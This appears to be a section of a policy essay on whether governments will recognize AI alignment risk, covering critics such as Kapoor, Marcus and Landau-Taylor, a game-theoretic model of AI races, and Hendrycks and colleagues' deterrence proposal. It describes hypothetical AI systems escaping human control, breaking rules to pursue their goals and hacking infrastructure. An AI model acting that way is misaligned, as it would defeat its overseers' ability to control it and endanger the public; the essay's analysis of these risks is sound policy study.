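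Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They have founded an organization that will, among other things, measure how close AI is to automating AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through years of clinical trials.

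They therefore want many defences against AI risks, "of which alignment is only one part". They consider the most neglected defence to be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they can't rely on every developer aligning its models or on keeping the models away from people who would misuse them.

Kapoor and colleagues would easily pass the test of understanding proposed early in this report, so their view is a problem for the third premise. An informed minister could take their advice, and might be right to. She would put money into secure computers and better institutions, and treat alignment as one concern among several.

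Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence. In one of their projects, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, and Kapoor and colleagues believe the gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. Until AI can do open-ended research, it can't redesign itself without help.

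However, clinical trials delay a new drug because its maker obeys the regulator. An AI system that was already breaking rules to pursue its goals wouldn't wait for approval, so the obstacles that slow AI's benefits may slow a loss of control much less. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that resilience also helps here, since making a power station harder to hack makes it harder for a misaligned AI to hack too.

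The political scientist James Fearon gives another reason for discounting the danger. He asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't, by hypothesis, conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is correct and answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which means that most thought it less likely than that.

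People can also worry about AI safety while doubting AI's current power. Marcus (2026), in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, criticizes people who warn that superhuman AI is imminent for believing the industry's hype, yet he thinks society should work much harder on safety. Even ten or 20 years, he writes, is "not a lot". His doubts about the technology have held up poorly wherever answers are easy to check, but his view shows that whether someone considers the risk serious depends partly on how long they think it will take to fix and how much time they want to spare.

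### Racing despite the danger

A leader who sees the alignment risk may still press ahead. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, worried that rival nations might race towards superhuman AI even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. Each would prefer that both went slowly, but would be tempted to hurry if the other went slowly and afraid not to if the other hurried. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who can't bear to fall behind will accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

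By their account, Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high.

Miller compared AI companies to a racehorse that probably won't win, but whose loss would end the world. A gambler should bet everything on her, because he will collect his winnings if she wins and be dead if she loses. The analogy explains why an ordinary investor might buy shares in a reckless AI company, since his few thousand dollars barely change the world's chances. It explains much less about the head of the company, whose decisions can change those chances.

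Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, gave the simplest reply to worries about an AI race. She argued that nobody would profit if AI escaped human control and killed everyone, whereas somebody would have profited if the Germans had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world. Losing control of AI would harm the winner of the race too, so rivals have a strong shared interest in preventing it.

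Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turned this reply into a mathematical model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, and then both states suffer a cost C. When a state's chance of winning is p, and losing the race safely is worth nothing, its expected payoff is

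p × (s − (1 − s) × C) − (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C

where s is the chance that its own AI would stay under control if it won, and r is the same for its rival. Both s and r are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for one that pauses.

Suppose the two are evenly matched, so that p is 50% if they make the same choice. With one of the model's settings for technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%. If C is 3, racing then gives it 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, while pausing would have given it 0.50. The same calculation for other cases gives these payoffs:

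| Cost of losing control (C) | Rival pauses, state pauses | Rival pauses, state races | Rival races, state pauses | Rival races, state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, it should pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and race if it doesn't. Above about 8.9 times, it should pause even if its rival races.

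Anyone who believes that losing control could mean human extinction would surely consider that loss more than nine times as bad as winning is good. So if the model is right, a leader who believes there is a 15% risk of extinction has no selfish reason to race, and one who races probably doesn't believe the risk is that high. The argument's problems would then be mostly in its second and third premises.

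The answer changes if one side is ahead. If the leading state would win 80% of the time, it will stick to a joint pause for almost any level of harm from losing control, because it expects to win anyway. Its rival will stick to one only if that harm is above about 3.1, so the two governments could agree completely about the danger and still choose differently.

Roussel and colleagues admit that they treat a country as a single rational player and C as a known fact. A president facing an election in two years may care more about being seen to win. They also assume the 15% risk, based on expert surveys. A minister who has never heard of goal misgeneralization, the failure in the coin experiment, may think the risk is close to zero. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until people can show it is safe.

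They argue that governments have begun to see the potential harm as greater, pointing to the safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. But their examples of government action end in 2024, before Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name.

### Whether to persuade governments that AI is powerful

If the four premises held, people worried about alignment could safely tell governments how powerful AI will be and leave them to recognize the alignment risk themselves. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that this would backfire. He believes that for a century the US government has developed every powerful new technology for military purposes. If activists convince the government that AI is the key to the future, he expects it to move the same research, and often the same researchers, into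 military laboratories.

He thinks the same activists have already made this mistake with entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which also worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million.

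Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether publicity might speed up the research they feared. Both thought it might, but he found neither especially interested in the question. Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI that year, was at least interested enough in how elites would react to ask his readers for historical cases and studies.

Landau-Taylor's history of the AI companies is a bigger problem for the fourth premise than for the others. Musk and Sutskever had heard about AI's danger as well as its power. They built it anyway, as did the founders of Anthropic, partly because they thought it would be safer in their own hands. It is harder to say how much the activists sped up AI development, since large companies had good commercial reasons to pursue AI without them.

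His claim about governments is a little too strong. Nixon gave up biological weapons although trials had shown how powerful they could be. But by then the United States had been developing them for 26 years, so the case only modestly supports his critics.

Landau-Taylor assumes that members of the movement want to delay AI until governments become wiser, and he sees American government getting worse. Members replied that they mainly want time for technical research on alignment, which accumulates even while governments decline. Some of them, however, doubted that even a century of such research would be enough. Others said that most policy groups work on transparency, safety research and international agreements rather than seeking a pause.

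One critic argued that government money would help safety far more than capabilities, because the world was spending about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. On these rough figures, an extra $10 billion for each would multiply safety spending by 101 and capabilities spending by 1.05. Money doesn't solve problems at the same rate in both fields, but the difference is so large that the argument probably still holds. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion today, less than the critic's figure for annual capabilities spending.

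Another argument is that learning about AI's power can't lead governments to do much more harm, since they already do most of what someone who wanted faster AI would ask for. They subsidize it, remove regulations and talk about beating China, often without believing that AI will surpass people. Telling them about superhuman AI might make them more cautious in a race they had already joined.

If governments went further and took control of the most advanced projects, fewer teams could make a fatal mistake. But the remaining teams might be more hostile to one another, and whoever controlled an obedient superhuman AI could become a dictator. People who accept the whole case for alignment risk still disagree about whether to encourage government control.

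Some people who make this argument have considered leaving out extinction. When the US government asked for public comments on AI policy in 2025, one person planned to recommend a committee to investigate the dangers, like the one Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter. He considered saying only that nobody knew how soon people would create what was in effect a new intelligent species, and hoping that this would make officials uneasy. This approach depends heavily on the argument's second premise. It also follows a precedent that started with $6,000 in funding and led to the atomic bomb.

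Marcus makes a charge similar to Landau-Taylor's. He argues that people who warned of imminent superhuman AI gave its makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that the country's survival depended on their products. His example is Pete Hegseth's attempt to make Anthropic allow the Pentagon any lawful use of Claude. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the movement imagined officials who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and didn't consider what real officials would do with a technology described to them as "the hinge of history".

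Mock's complaint is a good objection to any argument that treats leaders as rational. But Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason for Hegseth's aggression. Hegseth might have been just as angry at a truck supplier that restricted where the army could drive its trucks. The Pentagon was also overruled in court. Linford (2026), in *A court affirms an AI lab's right to say no*, reports that in August 2026 a federal judge threw out its blacklisting of Anthropic as unlawful retaliation.

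### Loss of control as a threat to the state

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They address governments in the language of national security and name three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape control. A reader interested in the first two will also come across the third.

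Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the third threat, loss of control, with an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and an owner who runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and people might be unable to follow what the systems were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that let this process run at full speed would probably lose control. They also expect states to be tempted, because the same process could put one of them permanently ahead.

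Their main remedy is deterrence. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Rivals would do this because the state might lose control of its AI or use it to crush everyone else.

The second reason requires no knowledge of alignment. A general who has never heard of alignment but clearly sees AI's strategic value would want to stop an enemy from building superintelligence. If deterrence worked, leaders could therefore reduce alignment risk without recognizing the risk. Neither Muehlhauser's argument nor his doubts allowed for this possibility.

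Deterrence may not work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless, though they think either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving explosively. A deterred state also still has its own AI projects, which its leaders may trust too much.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because it would begin when AI showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, and armies want those abilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to frighten a government with what AI can do, because a defence minister who hears that a model can break into any network may want to buy it. Warnings about alignment failures have this problem much less, because the minister has no use for a model that ignores her orders.
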